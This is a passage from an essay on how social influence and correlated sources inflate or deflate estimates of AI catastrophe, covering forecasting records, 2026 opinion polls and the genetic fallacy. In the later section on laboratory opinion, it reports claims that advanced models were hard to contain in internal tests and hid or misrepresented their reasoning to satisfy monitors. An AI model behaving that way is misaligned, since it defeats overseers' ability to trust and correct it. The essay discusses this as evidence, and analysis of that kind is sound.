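| Contagion | Anxious housemates make each other anxious | Everyone stays calm because everyone else looks calm |
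| Shared stakes | Doubt could cost someone a job in AI safety | Worry could cost someone a job at an AI company |
| Departures | Unworried members drift away | Worried employees resign |

Suppose Priya, whose estimate is 7.5% after her reading, takes a job where five colleagues repeat one sceptic's opinion. If that opinion should halve her odds, her estimate should fall to about 4%. If she counts the opinion five times, her estimate falls to about 0.25%. This is the same mistake that took her to 72% when her friends repeated a pessimist's opinion.

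People who repeat a forecast sometimes distort it in a way that works against their own argument. Shendruk, who was arguing that p(doom) figures have no data behind them, quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and then made it more alarming by restating it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

The mechanisms may still be stronger among people who worry about AI risk. People who dismiss it seldom move in together because of it or meet every week to discuss it, so they have fewer chances to polarize. But they can underrate the danger simply by not thinking about it.

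YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the technology alone can't explain why their views diverged. Liberals may have amplified the warnings, or conservatives may have attenuated them. Choosing between these explanations requires first deciding how worried people should be.

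### The record of AI forecasts

Past forecasts are one way to judge the community without relying on today's experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

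Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low or too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasts were lower, but the score had reached 94% by September.

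Todd, an effective altruist, scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he did not score rationalists as a group. But the AI 2027 scenario, which many outsiders thought absurdly fast, has turned out to be one of the most accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. The scenario's revenue figure was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

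Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress, though the group that did worse varied. In a contest that began in 2021, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters underestimated progress on two difficult tests, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Specialists did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, where the two groups failed to persuade each other about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had been answered so far. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put only a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

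Across all the questions, however, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Optimism made the specialists less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be right.

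This record should raise our opinion of people who said that AI would advance quickly. It is a reason to listen to them about how soon more powerful systems will arrive. It does much less to show whether those systems will kill everyone, because p(doom) depends on two separate judgements:

p(doom) = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose Priya's 7.5% comes from a 50% chance that such AI arrives by 2040 and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does. A sceptical friend also puts the chance of arrival at 50%, but the chance of catastrophe after that at only 0.2%, for a total of 0.1%. If they both raise the chance of arrival to 90% because of the forecasting record, her estimate rises to 13.5% and his to 0.18%, so hers is still 75 times as high. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who argued in 2023 had a similar disagreement. Both groups expected very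 capable AI by 2100, but they differed on how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

Judgements about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be are partly connected. If researchers need time to learn how to control powerful AI, its early arrival makes a catastrophe more likely. People who understood the technology well enough to foresee its progress might also understand its dangers better. The tournament offers little support for this second connection, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. But only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the result might be different for those alone.

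It is also too early to test the estimates of catastrophe directly. Someone who in 2023 put the risk at 25% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would have expected only about a 1% chance of a catastrophe by now. Our survival so far is almost as likely under that estimate as it would be if AI were harmless.

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record than forecasts about its abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his mistake. Most of the forecasters Todd scored were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. People who predicted rapid technical progress and slow social change have therefore done best so far, which should encourage both sceptics such as Narayanan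 and Kapoor and people who expected powerful AI soon.

### Public and laboratory opinion in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, worry about AI extinction had spread far beyond the rationalist and AI safety communities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) presents this combined 73% alongside five random-sample surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold this view.

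A person can be very concerned about something they think is 1% likely, because it would be so terrible, so the 73% doesn't measure how likely people think catastrophe is. When YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, 43% gave one of the two most worried answers. The 73% came from a question about whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to say yes to, so the 30-point difference doesn't mean that concern rose by that much. YouGov's own figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June.

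Researchers and AI company staff have also begun to voice concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

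If the public is worried about AI because it heard the rationalists' warnings, its worry is not further evidence that the rationalists were right, though a newcomer could take it that way.

The poll is weak confirmation. Quinnipiac published it three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and introduced it by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Few of the people it telephoned can have examined the arguments, so Priya shouldn't count them as hundreds of independent judges.

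The public's worries only partly matched the rationalists'. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. About half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March, so the summer's break-ins and warnings had apparently not altered their general opinion. Much of the public's unease seems to come from other sources, such as distrust of AI companies' leaders, which 74% expressed.

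The employees' fears are better evidence because they rest partly on things outsiders have not seen. Mills's sources said that advanced models had become hard to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Unlike forecasts of AI progress, findings like these bear on whether powerful AI would lead to catastrophe.

Even so, two dozen sources provide fewer than two dozen independent pieces of evidence. Suppose Priya gives each source a modest likelihood ratio of 1.2. If every source had separate evidence, her estimate would rise from 7.5% to about 87%. If everyone at OpenAI was reacting to one set of tests and everyone at Anthropic to another, she would have only two pieces of evidence, and her estimate should rise to about 10.5%. She probably has somewhere between two and two dozen. People who are willing to talk to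 a reporter about their fears may also be more worried than their colleagues.

Christiano's statement is similarly hard to count as independent evidence. He publicly disagreed with much of Yudkowsky's certainty in 2022, so he could evidently reach his own conclusions, and he seems to have become more worried since. But he has discussed AI risk with the same people for many years.

### A subculture's story and the genetic fallacy

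Some critics think that a small group's story has reached the public without enough scrutiny. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that to judge Coxon's warning we need to understand the people giving such warnings. Duncan says the loudest warnings come from one 25-year-old internet subculture whose former members now staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them. In December 2025 nearly 500 people attended the subculture's winter ceremony in a Berkeley music hall, where the organizer told them at the darkest point that he didn't think humanity would survive.

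In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the industry. He points out that the claims in Coxon's posts were years old, and says journalists hardly asked where they came from because they assumed that the people building AI must know best. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth that brilliant men are creating things no one else can understand, and that the danger of AI is part of this myth.

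Ball's complaint about deference is fair, but the dates don't fit well with his claim that the industry imposed the story on the public. Yudkowsky was warning about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Ball himself mentions a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Duncan's version, in which people who already held these beliefs went to work in the industry, is more plausible. A desire for publicity also doesn't easily explain why staff would anonymously tell a reporter that their employers' next products are unsafe to sell, although critics can answer that "too powerful to release" is a flattering description of a product.

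Even if Duncan is right about where the belief came from, it could still be true. Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was a bad reason to believe in the ring, but chemists accept it because experiments support it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's own case is closer to a newcomer's. At Oxford he learned to accept a distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on the world, while most Harvard students of his generation learned to reject it. Cohen was disturbed to realise that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. But this didn't show that Harvard was right, since the Harvard students would probably have accepted the distinction if they had gone to Oxford.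 Similarly, a newcomer who realises they would have stayed at 2% in Ohio has learned that Berkeley influenced their estimate, but not which estimate is more accurate.

The origin of a belief matters when people offer agreement as evidence. Priya needn't care who wrote an argument if she has checked it herself, but if she believes it because 20 clever people do, she needs to know whether they would have disagreed had it been bad. If all 20 learned it from the same essays, and found friends and jobs through believing it, their agreement is much weaker evidence. She should then remove most of the weight she gave to their agreement, but not go below the estimate that her own reading supports.

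Priya should treat sceptics the same way. Marx, Messer and Ball all suggest that talk of extinction serves people with something to sell. If they reached this view separately, their agreement is some support for it, but if the idea spread from one critic to the next, she should count it roughly once. Either way, it is a claim about why people issue warnings, not about what AI will do.

The source of a p(doom) estimate (a probability of AI catastrophe) matters more than the source of most technical claims because so little of the estimate can be checked. A mathematician can accept a computer-verified proof without considering who wrote it, but someone outside Anthropic who hears that its models hide their reasoning has to decide how far to trust the people who say so. If AI companies published their tests for such behavior in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, it would matter much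 less that many of the people warning about catastrophe know each other.
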